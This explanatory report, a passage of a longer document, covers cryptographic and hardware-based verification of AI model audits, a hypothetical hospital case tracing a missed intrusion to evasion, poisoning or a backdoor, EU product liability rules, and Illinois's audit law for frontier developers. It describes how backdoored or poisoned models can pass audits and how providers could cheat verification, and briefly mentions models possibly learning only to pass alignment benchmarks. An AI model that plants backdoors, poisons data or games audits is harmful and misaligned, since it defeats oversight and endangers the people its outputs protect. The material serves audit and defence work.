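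Compression causes a different problem, because the protocol lets a provider have a compressed model audited and then serve the full one, with an attestation that the compressed model was derived from it. Customers would then see a score for a model they aren't using. In this experiment, the two models' MMLU scores differed by 7.5 percentage points. That is more than chance would usually produce with 500 questions, although the GPU run also allowed longer inputs, which may explain some of the difference. Auditors should insist on testing the version that customers will use.

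### Trusting the maker of the chip

Anyone who relies on an attestation has to trust the company that made the hardware. Song objects that this only moves the trust to the maker's keys, its firmware and its ability to stop secrets from leaking. If someone extracts a signing key, they can sign an attestation for a model that never ran.

In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a machine could attack enclaves from more than one maker by interfering with the machine's memory. The makers fixed some weaknesses with updates. Intel and AMD responded to other attacks by saying that their products are not designed to resist someone who can physically tamper with the machine.

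That reply is reasonable for a company that rents an enclave to keep its data from strangers. It is less reassuring in an audit, where the provider being audited may own the machine and have months to attack it. Schnabl and colleagues say their design should withstand physical attackers, but these makers don't promise that protection. The enclave should therefore run in a data centre that the provider does not control. Amazon's hardware meets that condition unless Amazon is the provider being audited.

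Attestations also identify the enclave's software, so auditors can reject versions with known weaknesses. Auditors can also run the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that a cheater would have to break every maker's hardware to forge a consistent result. But this raises the risk of theft, because breaking any one maker's hardware would be enough to steal the weights or the test.

### Checking a sum without seeing the numbers

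A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it requires no trusted chip. A very simple malware detector illustrates the idea.

Suppose the detector counts the suspicious commands and the encrypted sections in a file, multiplies each count by a secret weight and adds the results. The weights are 4 for suspicious commands and 2 for encrypted sections, so a file with three suspicious commands and one encrypted section scores 3 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 14. The provider wants to prove that this score is correct without revealing the weights.

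Before the audit, the provider raises 5 to the power of each weight, divides each result by 23 and publishes the remainders. For a weight of 4, 5⁴ is 625, which leaves a remainder of 4. For a weight of 2, 5² is 25, which leaves 2. These remainders are a commitment, because changing the weights would change the remainders.

When the provider reports a score of 14, the auditor cubes the first published number and multiplies the result by the second. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. The auditor also computes 5¹⁴, which leaves the same remainder. The two match because multiplying powers of 5 adds their exponents, so the first calculation is equivalent to raising 5 to the power of 3 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 14. If the provider had claimed a score of 10, the auditor would have rejected the claim because 5¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 9.

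With a prime as small as 23, anyone can find the weights by trying all the powers. Real systems use primes hundreds of digits long, for which nobody knows a practical way to find the weights on ordinary computers. They also mix a secret random number into each commitment, since otherwise an outsider could guess small weights and check the guesses.

The score itself still reveals information about the weights. An auditor who had the scores of two suitable files could work out both weights with school algebra. Zero-knowledge proofs hide everything except the result and what can be deduced from it.

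Neural networks need more than this, because they multiply hidden numbers by each other and apply functions that are not sums. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual approach. Software rewrites the calculation as additions and multiplications of remainders, and uses tables of permitted input and output pairs for the other functions. The provider then encodes every intermediate result in a polynomial, commits to the polynomial and reveals its value at a few random points.

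A few points are enough because two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than one million points. If the auditor picks a point at random from 2¹²⁴ possibilities, a false record has less than one chance in 10³¹ of going unnoticed. In practice, the provider derives the points from a hash of its own commitment, so it cannot choose points that would hide a false record. The auditor can therefore check the finished proof months later without contacting the provider.

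### From 110 weights to 400 billion

Auditors began to use these proofs on small models. ZKAudit (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) proves statements about a model's training and data without revealing either. Scaramuzza and colleagues report that it works on the image classifier MobileNet v2 and on a recommendation model, and that auditors can use it to look for censorship or copyrighted training data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies proofs of training to language models. For a sample of 512 tokens, proving took 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million weights and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion.

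Scaramuzza and colleagues' own framework, ZKMLOps, organises the steps of an audit around existing proof software. In their example, a bank proves that its approved model calculated a credit risk score from approved data. They measured the time needed to prove a single answer on a desktop-class computer:

| Model | Weights | Time to prove | 
|---|---|---|
| Income classifier | 110 | 0.4–0.6 seconds |
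| Credit risk network | 7,800 | 0.74 seconds |
| MobileNet v2, five versions | 415,000 to 3.5 million | 7.7–7.9 seconds |

Checking a proof for either of the two small models took at most a third of a second. But the credit risk network normally computes an answer in about 7 millionths of a second, and proving that answer took 0.74 seconds, roughly 100,000 times as long. At that rate, one computer would need about five days to produce proofs for all 606,000 files in the EMBER2024 test.

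The proof times for MobileNet are hard to extrapolate. The largest version performs 30 times as many multiplications as the smallest, yet its proof took no longer. Scaramuzza and colleagues explain that the software padded all five calculations to the same length. A model that did not fit into that length would take longer. The researchers also ran each version only once.

Language models have millions of times as many weights as the credit risk network, but specialised systems have made it feasible to prove their runs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a 32-billion-weight model's work on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, for about six cents. However, Sable is not zero-knowledge. Each proof leaks a little about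 the model, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

The largest model with a published proof system by late 2026 appears to be Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, proves Maverick's answers without revealing the weights. Solberg reports that one H100, a data-centre GPU, proves about 111 tokens per second when it processes 24 texts of 1,024 tokens together. That is about nine seconds of GPU time per text. According to Song, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server takes to read the same text.

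By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the one token that follows the text. This would be enough to check a language model's verdict of "malicious" or "harmless" on a suspicious script, provided each verdict is a single token, but not to check a written explanation. Many scripts are also longer than 1,024 tokens, which is only about 4,000 characters. Sable checks whole replies and handles up to 16,384 tokens.

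A provider could save computation by proving only a random sample of its answers. It must commit to all its answers before learning which ones it has to prove, or it could use the approved model only for those. Suppose it secretly uses a cheaper model for 10% of answers and has to prove one in 1,000. Each answer has one chance in 10,000 of exposing the fraud, so the chance of detection is 63% after 10,000 answers and 99% after 50,000. Sampling therefore works well against a provider that cheats routinely, but it provides almost no evidence that any particular verdict came from the approved model.

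### A whole-number copy of the model

Zero-knowledge proofs work with whole numbers, while ordinary models use decimals that the computer rounds at every step. Because of this rounding, the result can depend on the order in which numbers are added. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice leaves 1,000, because each sum is rounded back down. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU may add numbers in a different order each time, depending on how many other requests it is handling, so there may be no single correct output to prove.

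Sable and FlashProve therefore convert the model into a whole-number version with fixed rounding rules, which behaves slightly differently from the original. Solberg found that Sable's most likely next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions, but two other converted models scored within 1.6 percentage points of their originals on MMLU. Scaramuzza and colleagues report relative errors of up to 0.1% for the smaller models that tools like theirs convert. Even an error that small could matter near a threshold of 0.8, because a file that scores 0.8003 in the product might score 0.7997 in the proof.

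A provider can avoid the mismatch by serving customers the whole-number version, which is then the version the auditor should test. Song argues that providers will not want to change how they serve their models, and proposes proving randomly chosen parts of the ordinary calculation, within a tolerance for rounding. At the default settings, though, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every answer and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch crude substitutions, such as sending a request to a smaller model. Lowering the limit on skipped computation from a half to a tenth would make the proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation.

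### Choosing between them

| | Enclave (Attestable Audits) | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor must trust | The hardware maker and the safety of the machine | Cryptographic assumptions and the proof software |
| Cost | 2.2 times the same processor without an enclave | 71–93 times ordinary reading time for FlashProve, about 100,000 times for a small network |
| Largest model shown | 8 billion weights | 400.7 billion weights |
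| Who sees the test | The auditor, and the regulator who approves it | The provider as well |

The difference in scale reflects the prototypes more than the techniques, since larger enclaves with GPUs exist. An enclave is the practical choice for a full test with hundreds of thousands of files. A zero-knowledge proof makes more sense for a few important answers, or when the parties cannot agree on a hardware maker to trust.

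Zero-knowledge proofs also rely on software that may contain bugs. Solberg notes that a computer has checked the mathematics of FlashProve's protocol, but FlashProve's developers only tested the programs that carry it out. The proof software in ZKMLOps relies on a problem that a large quantum computer could solve, so someone might eventually be able to forge its proofs. Scaramuzza and colleagues accept this risk for bank audits, whose results matter for five to ten years.

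To produce a zero-knowledge proof, the provider has to run the model on the test files itself, so it sees them. The auditor should therefore have the provider commit to the model before it receives the files. Otherwise, the provider could train the model on the files and then produce a valid proof of an excellent score.

### What a valid proof establishes

Both techniques support the narrow claim that the model with a given hash gave a given score on a given test. The claim covers only what went into the hash, so the hash should include the weights, the threshold, and the software that converts files into numbers.

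The claim also does not establish which model customers get. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the "deployment integrity gap" and say that their framework does not close it. An attestation from the running service would close it, as in the last two steps of Attestable Audits. A proof with each answer would also close it, but would require much more computation.

A regulator who can get neither secure-hardware evidence nor a zero-knowledge proof may have to keep testing the service. In *Towards a Secure Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Elahi, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a tool that sends a deployed system disguised, randomly chosen test inputs at random times and compares its score with its score before deployment. The tool runs in an enclave on AMD hardware to protect the test. A matching score is weaker evidence that the model is the same than a matching hash,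 because two detectors can both catch 94% of malware but miss different files.

Even a perfect match does not show that the model is safe. Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor in an intrusion detector, so that it passes any connection containing a certain sequence of 16 random bytes. An auditor tests the detector on 10,000 connections, and it classifies 9,700 correctly. The chance that any of the 10,000 contains the sequence by accident is far below one in a billion billion. The provider then publishes a valid proof that the model with this hash scored 97%, which is true, but the model still contains the backdoor.

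A month later, the attacker sends hostile traffic containing the 16 bytes, and the detector lets it through. The provider can still produce a valid proof for that verdict, because the approved model did compute "harmless" from that input. The attacker didn't need to steal a signing key or exploit a flaw in the cryptography. The proof does rule out a model swap after the audit, so investigators know the approved model already contained the fault.

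## A missed intrusion: finding out afterwards whether the AI was attacked

Anyone who already knew about the 16-byte backdoor could test for it in seconds. After a real break-in, investigators at first know only that the detector let hostile traffic through, so they have to consider every possible cause.

In this hypothetical case, a hospital buys an intrusion detector early in 2028. The detector is a neural network that scores each network connection between 0 and 1 and blocks those that score 0.8 or more. The provider retrains it every few months, partly on traffic that customers submit. One night in May, it scores a connection 0.41 and lets it through. The connection belongs to an intruder, who explores the network for nine days and then encrypts the hospital's servers. Surgeons postpone an operation as a result, and the patient suffers permanent kidney damage. A nurse who had connected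 a personal laptop to the network loses family photographs.

### Five explanations

The explanations can overlap, since an intruder who evades a detector usually does so by exploiting a natural vulnerability, as Skylight did with Cylance.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | Other recordings of the same kind of attack also score low | Removing one inessential part of the traffic raises the score sharply |
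| Natural vulnerability | Genuine, harmless traffic taught the model to trust the feature that lowered the score | The feature occurs in no legitimate traffic |
| Evasion | Earlier connections from the intruder show small variations and falling scores | The traffic contains nothing that the break-in did not need |
| Poisoning | Versions trained before certain examples arrived catch the attack | Older versions give the same low score |
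| Altered weights or settings | The hash or threshold differs from the provider's release | The released model also gives 0.41 |

Nearly all of this depends on whether somebody recorded the connection itself. A log that holds only the time, the address and the score gives investigators nothing to run through the model again. Many detectors also use earlier traffic, such as how many connections an address opened in the past minute, so the record has to include those figures too.

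Suppose that the hospital kept everything. The investigators first check the hash of the model on the hospital's machine, and it matches the provider's release. This proves little, because the intruder had nine days to alter the model and restore the original. A hash recorded on the night of the intrusion and stored elsewhere would be better evidence, and an attestation from secure hardware would be better still. But when the investigators run the recorded connection through the provider's copy of the model, they again get 0.41. The released model misses this attack, so nobody had to alter the weights or the threshold to cause the miss.

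Next they remove parts of the traffic. The intruder's tool wraps its commands in data that imitates a popular backup program, and when they remove the wrapping, the score rises to 0.91. The detector can therefore recognise the attack itself, which makes an ordinary error unlikely. However, hacking tools often imitate common software to hide from human analysts, so the wrapping does not prove that the intruder was trying to fool the AI. Test connections on the preceding nights would be much stronger evidence of that. The logs contain none, but the intruder could have practised on another copy of the product.

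The February version of the model scores the same connection 0.90, and the April version scores it 0.41. The training data added between the two releases include 300 connections that resemble the wrapping, all labelled harmless. If they came from dozens of customers who use the backup program, the model has a natural vulnerability. If a single account opened in March submitted them all, poisoning is more likely, though one large customer with a new backup system would leave the same record.

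### Why a replay may not match

Because of rounding, the log might show 0.4102 and the replay 0.4097. Rounding also complicates zero-knowledge proofs, and the problem is worse when the model stores numbers with fewer bits. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. In a common 16-bit format, adding them in that order gives 0.2002, while adding 0.1 and 0.2 first gives 0.2012. In a 32-bit format, the two results differ by less than one part in ten million.

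According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab showed in September 2025 why language models give varying answers even when they always choose the most likely word. The main reason is that the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, changes. Willison quotes the company as saying that servers without GPUs have the same problem. The hospital's score could therefore depend slightly on how much other traffic the server was handling at the time.

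A difference of 0.0005 does not matter for a score so far below the threshold. Such a small difference can matter more when a language model writes out its analysis. If two words are almost equally likely, rounding can determine which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that word.

Developers have since found ways to make replays exact. One is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which slows the server. *LLM-42* (2026) instead lets the server generate text in the usual fast way, periodically recomputes a fixed number of recent tokens, and corrects the text if the results differ. The extra work is roughly proportional to the share of traffic that must be reproducible. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that newer serving software has reduced the overhead of exact reproduction but still runs noticeably slower in that mode. A provider might therefore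 reserve exact reproduction for decisions close to the threshold.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a method that allows for differences between replays. A verifier with a trusted copy of the model scores how well each token of the provider's output fits that model, then combines the scores of many tokens to decide whether the specified model or some other configuration probably produced them. This suits a check on a month of output, but a single verdict of "harmless" may be only one token long, which leaves almost no scores to combine.

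All these methods need records from the time of the decision. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends keeping the exact model version, the software and hardware environment, the settings, the requests and hashes of the raw results. It adds that even a complete record makes a result repeatable only under the intended conditions and does not guarantee identical output. A practical alternative to an exact match is to replay the connection a hundred times with different batch sizes. If the scores range from 0.4090 to 0.4110, a logged score of 0.4102 is consistent with the released model, while 0.47 would need another explanation.

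### An alarm for manipulated inputs

The provider might offer a second model that flags inputs someone has manipulated to fool the first. Suppose it catches 90% of manipulated inputs and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, and that one input in 10,000 is manipulated. A million connections then include 100 manipulated ones, of which the alarm flags 90. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones. The chance that a flagged connection was manipulated is:

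90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

That is the right figure for a connection picked at random, but the investigators already know that theirs carried a break-in and that the detector missed it. They should start from the share of *missed break-ins* that involve manipulation. Suppose that the million connections include 1,000 hostile ones, and that the 100 manipulated connections are among them. If the detector misses 5% of the 900 ordinary attacks and 45% of the 100 manipulated ones, it misses 45 of each. Half of all missed break-ins then involve manipulation, and the same flag means something very different:

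(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 98.9%

| Chance of manipulation before the alarm is consulted | After a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 48% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 91% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 99% | 9% |

The provider and the hospital could argue for different rows of this table, but neither has good data to support its choice, because nobody knows how many missed break-ins involve manipulation of the AI.

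The alarm's measured error rates also don't apply here. The 1% false flag rate comes from tests on ordinary clean traffic, while a hacking tool that imitates a backup program is unusual even if nobody designed it to fool an AI. If the alarm flags 20% of such traffic, a flag raises the probability that the AI was attacked from 50% to only 82%. An intruder who prepared for the alarm could also reduce the 90% catch rate. If the catch rate is 30% and the false flag rate is 20%, the probability is 60% after a flag and 47% after no flag, so the alarm hardly helps.

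### The difficulty of detecting manipulation

Better alarms are hard to build for a mathematical reason. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, considers a detector that labels images and can also reject them as manipulated. It is robust up to a distance ε if it labels the original image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within that distance. Tramèr showed how to turn it into a classifier that never has to reject an altered image and withstands alterations up to ε/2:

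1. Run the detector on the image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 until you find one that it accepts, and use that image's label.

If the attacker moved the image by at most ε/2, the original lies within the search area, so the search always finds something. Whatever it finds is at most ε from the original, and within that distance the detector correctly labels every image it accepts.

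The search would take far too long in practice. But nobody knows how to make classifiers that robust even with unlimited computing time, so a detector that implies an extraordinarily robust classifier is suspect. For example, a detector that is robust on 90% of small photographs when attackers may change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps implies a classifier that is robust on 90% when they may change each pixel by up to 4. The best classifier at the time was robust on about 79%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art, although none of their developers had claimed such a breakthrough. Other researchers completely broke many of these detectors.

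The 79% figure is now out of date, but the theorem still holds, and NIST's 2025 taxonomy reaches the same conclusion about the difficulty. However, the theorem concerns attackers who can adapt to the detector, and the hospital's intruder acted before the investigators chose their methods. A provider could preserve this advantage by keeping one alarm secret and using it only in investigations, so that intruders can't adapt to it. Investigators can also use evidence from outside the input, such as earlier test connections.

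### From the wrong decision back to the training data

The 300 backup connections call for a different tool. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed the first method for tracing a wrong decision back to the poisoned examples behind it. One poisoned example usually has little effect, so the method works with groups:

1. Estimate how forgetting each training example would change the model's weights, and divide the examples into two groups with similar effects.
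2. Make a copy of the model forget one group, and run the misjudged input again.
3. If the copy is at least as confident of the wrong answer as the original model was, discard the group as innocent.
4. Divide the remaining examples and repeat until there is no innocent group left to discard.

In a test with 600,000 files from the EMBER series, the method took about an hour and found 98.2% of the poisoned files. Of the files it flagged, 99.2% were poisoned. Attackers could make the method less accurate by adding decoys that resemble both kinds of data, but the decoys also weakened the attack. On a face recognition model, they reduced the share of flagged data that was poisoned from 99.8% to 94.1% and the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 21%.

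The method can also help distinguish poisoning from other causes. An evasion attack or an ordinary error usually depends on fine details of the whole model, so making the model forget either group disturbs the wrong answer. If the first round finds no innocent group, investigators can rule out poisoning. Shan and colleagues tested this on 100 ordinary errors and 400 evasion attacks for each of five datasets, and the method never wrongly reported poisoning. By the rule of three, zero false reports in 100 ordinary errors on the malware data is still compatible with a false report rate of up to 3%.

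But these tests did not include the hospital's problem. If the model learned to trust the wrapping from genuine backup traffic, making it forget those 300 connections would also correct the wrong answer, so the method would probably identify them as the cause whether or not anyone had planted them. To establish intent, investigators need reliable records of who submitted the data. Shan and colleagues also warn of "false flag" attacks, in which someone crafts an input so that the tool implicates an innocent contributor. They want a person to confirm any result before it has lasting consequences.

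Later work has extended tracing to other ways of supplying a model with data. In federated learning, customers train copies of a model on their own data and send the provider only the resulting changes, so the provider has no central dataset to search. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first method for identifying malicious participants in this setting.

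Other methods deal with language models that look up documents before they answer, as an AI assistant might consult threat reports before it judges a connection. An attacker can plant a false report among those documents without touching the training data. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) traces a wrong answer to the passages responsible, down to individual characters. It tested six models against five families of attack and found that noisier search results made wrong answers harder to attribute to one planted text. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) looks for influential words that recur across the retrieved documents, so it can miss an attack that relies on a single document, though such an attack is also less likely to work.

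### Six months of logs

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)* reproduces the purposes these logs must serve: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the product after sale, and helping the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation. These purposes do not include replaying a decision. For remote biometric identification, the minimum record includes the input data of searches that produced a match. A face recognition system that misses someone produces no match, so the minimum does not cover the image an investigator would need most.

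Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (text at activeMind.legal). If an intrusion is discovered eight months after it happened, the provider could already have deleted the logs from that time.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI share. Suppose the hospital's console listed every connection scoring above 0.4 for an analyst to review. The usual logs would show the score of 0.41 but not whether the analyst saw the entry, dismissed it or thought a colleague was handling it.

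The hospital's detector is probably not high-risk, because of the cybersecurity exclusion described earlier, so neither Article is likely to bind its provider. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a record of security events but sets no minimum period for keeping it, so the hospital has to specify one in its contract.

### The new rules on defective products

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, including software, even if they were not negligent. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The date in the original text was 9 December, which left products first sold on that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected it.

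Under this Directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. The patient can claim for the kidney damage, and the nurse can claim for the photographs unless a free backup exists. The hospital cannot claim for its servers or lost income. Patients whose records the intruder only copied and published cannot claim, though data protection law may help them.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the product's very purpose is to prevent damage, the court must take into account any failure to do so. The recitals, in the text published by the Council of the EU, give a smoke alarm as an example. This rule favours the patient, but one miss does not prove a defect, since nobody can expect a detector to catch every intrusion. The February version's better performance does not prove a defect either,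 since the Directive does not treat a product as defective solely because a better one exists.

Once the patient's claim is plausible, the court must order the provider to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The hospital's incident report might be enough for this. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees the training data, and can require the provider to present the evidence in an understandable form. If the hospital holds the recording of the connection and the patient sues only the provider, national law determines whether the hospital has to hand over the recording.

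**Presumed defects.** The patient normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the court must presume a defect if:

- the provider fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, which includes lacking a logging function that the law requires;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage, as when a glass bottle explodes in normal use.

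The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that what remains to be proved is likely. The recitals name machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and the patient need not explain how the AI system works. The provider may rebut any of these presumptions.

Breaches of the Cyber Resilience Act can also directly inform a court's assessment of whether a connected product was defective, according to *Product Liability and Safety* (Schroeder, Weiler and colleagues, 2026).

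If a defect and an intruder together caused the damage, the provider still owes the patient full compensation. One example in the recitals is someone exploiting a product's cybersecurity vulnerability. The same rule applies if the hospital's analyst ignored a warning, though national law may let the provider recover part of the money from the hospital. Compensation can be reduced only if the injured person, or someone they are responsible for, was at fault. The nurse, for example, might receive less for failing to install security updates that would have prevented the loss.

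The provider cannot escape liability by arguing that the weakness arose only with the April update, because it controlled that update. Some countries allow a defence if the provider proves that even the most advanced knowledge of the time would not have revealed the defect. That defence might succeed for a cryptographically hidden backdoor, but it would be weak here if the provider could have found the problem by running the new model on old recordings of attacks.

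### When nobody can tell

Suppose that the court's expert cannot say who submitted the 300 connections, and gives these estimates:

| Explanation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Natural vulnerability that the intruder hit by chance | 50% |
| Natural vulnerability that the intruder exploited deliberately | 20% |
| Poisoning | 25% |
| Anything else, including ordinary error | 5% |

The probability that someone attacked the AI is 45%, so the expert can neither prove nor rule out an attack. But the probability that the April version had a specific weakness is 95%, because the first three explanations all involve one. The patient does not have to prove which explanation is true. The dispute is then whether the weakness made the detector less safe than the public may expect. A detector that trusts anything resembling a popular backup program probably is less safe than that. The patient must also connect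 the miss to the delayed operation, and the presumption about causation may help with this. If the patient succeeds on both points, the provider bears the loss despite the doubt about the attack.

The result changes if nobody kept a record of the connection. The expert could not then distinguish a specific weakness from an ordinary error, and the patient might be unable to show that a defect was likely. The provider cannot disclose a recording it does not have, so the first presumption may not apply. Unless the product lacked a logging function that the law required, the patient would probably bear the loss or have to sue the hospital under national law. A provider could therefore do better in court by keeping fewer records. The deadlines make this worse, because logs may have to be kept for only six months, even for high-risk systems, while claimants have three years from when they knew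 or should have known the relevant facts, and generally up to ten years after the product was placed on the market.

The hospital is in a weaker position because it has to rely on its contract or on national fault rules, and will usually have to prove its case without the Directive's presumptions. The Directive forbids providers from using contracts to limit their liability to injured people, but it does not stop them from capping the hospital's claims. If nobody can establish what happened, the hospital will probably bear its loss unless it is insured.

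The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims easier, including for businesses, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. The AI Act offers little to this hospital, whose best protection is a contract that requires the provider to keep every released model and the records needed for a replay, and to bear the loss if it cannot produce them.

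## Outside audits of frontier AI developers: the Illinois law and METR's review of Anthropic

A hospital can negotiate record-keeping with the company that sells it an intrusion detector, but it has no such influence over the developer of the general-purpose language model that the detector may run on. The detector's provider often has little influence either. If somebody tampers with that model's weights, every product that uses them is affected. Several US states have therefore turned to outside audits of model developers.

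Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill had passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). California and New York already required these developers to disclose how they manage risks, but relied on the developers' own reports.

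### What the Illinois auditor has to check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that makes malware detectors or weapons scanners falls outside the Act unless it also trains models on that scale.

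From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it deals with catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection of unreleased weights against theft and tampering, and risks from the developer's internal use of its models.

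The developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on the same date or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with the entire section of the Act containing these duties. That section also requires risk summaries for each new model and regular reports to the state's emergency management agency, and bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

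The main rules for the audit are:

- **Access.** The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the task, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking.
- **Findings.** The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The report must also explain the audit's methods and disclose conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.
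- **Publication.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

Even the state's agency and attorney general are entitled only to the redacted report, so they could find it hard to judge whether a redaction protects a trade secret or merely spares the company embarrassment.

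The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, including a failure to hold the audit, and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Publicity may be the stronger sanction if the published report contains enough information to attract attention.

The Act also lets a developer comply through an equivalent federal law designated by the state, but that law must require audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. Congress could instead override the state rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, criticises a leaked draft bill by Anthropic for how much state law it would have displaced.

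### Following a framework that may not work

A compliance audit can be done correctly and still leave the public at risk. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a filter will screen every request for help with biological weapons. An auditor confirms that the filter runs on all requests, that staff read its alerts within an hour and that a senior manager reviews it each quarter. The developer has kept its promise, but if the filter recognises only 60% of dangerous requests, the other 40% get through, and none of the auditor's checks would reveal this.

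To find the 60%, the auditor would have to attack the filter with requests whose correct classification is known, much as Skylight attacked Cylance's antivirus. The Illinois Act does not clearly require such a test. It requires each framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess the effectiveness of its safeguards, but lets the developer decide how demanding those assessments are. It also sets no limit on acceptable risk, so a developer with a modest framework may pass more easily than one with an ambitious framework.

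A compliance audit can still uncover faults, because safeguards often fail without their owners noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists on the company's document of the same name, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers for chemical and biological risks. An auditor who compared the written policy with the traffic the classifier actually screened might have found such a gap earlier.

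The ban on misleading statements may broaden the audit. If a developer tells the public that its models pose little risk, an auditor checking compliance with the ban has to ask what evidence supports that statement. The Illinois ban resembles the FTC's demand that Evolv have evidence before advertising its scanners, but it is weaker because it excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

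### An audit without a profession

Bramwell (2026) objects in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column on a site for accountants, that the Act describes "a profession that does not exist". The Act's wording partly supports this objection. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase from financial auditing, where the standards are published. There are no agreed equivalent standards for the safety of frontier models.

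In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) objects that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those benchmarks. An AI auditor has no record of a model's intentions comparable to the bank records an accountant can use to check a stated balance.

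Qualified auditors are also in short supply. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). By that standard, a two-person firm of former accountants could not audit a company with separate specialists in training data, reinforcement learning and model security.

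Supporters of the Act can reply that much of the work needs no new science. Established audit methods can show whether a company published its framework on time, whether the right manager approved a release, and who could copy the weights. The Act also gives the market almost 18 months to prepare, and Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consultancy Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Waiting for the profession to mature could take a long time, since firms have little reason to train auditors when there is no demand for them.

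These replies work for compliance audits, but they do not answer Cotra's objection, because money and demand alone cannot produce a valid test for a dangerous tendency that nobody knows how to measure.

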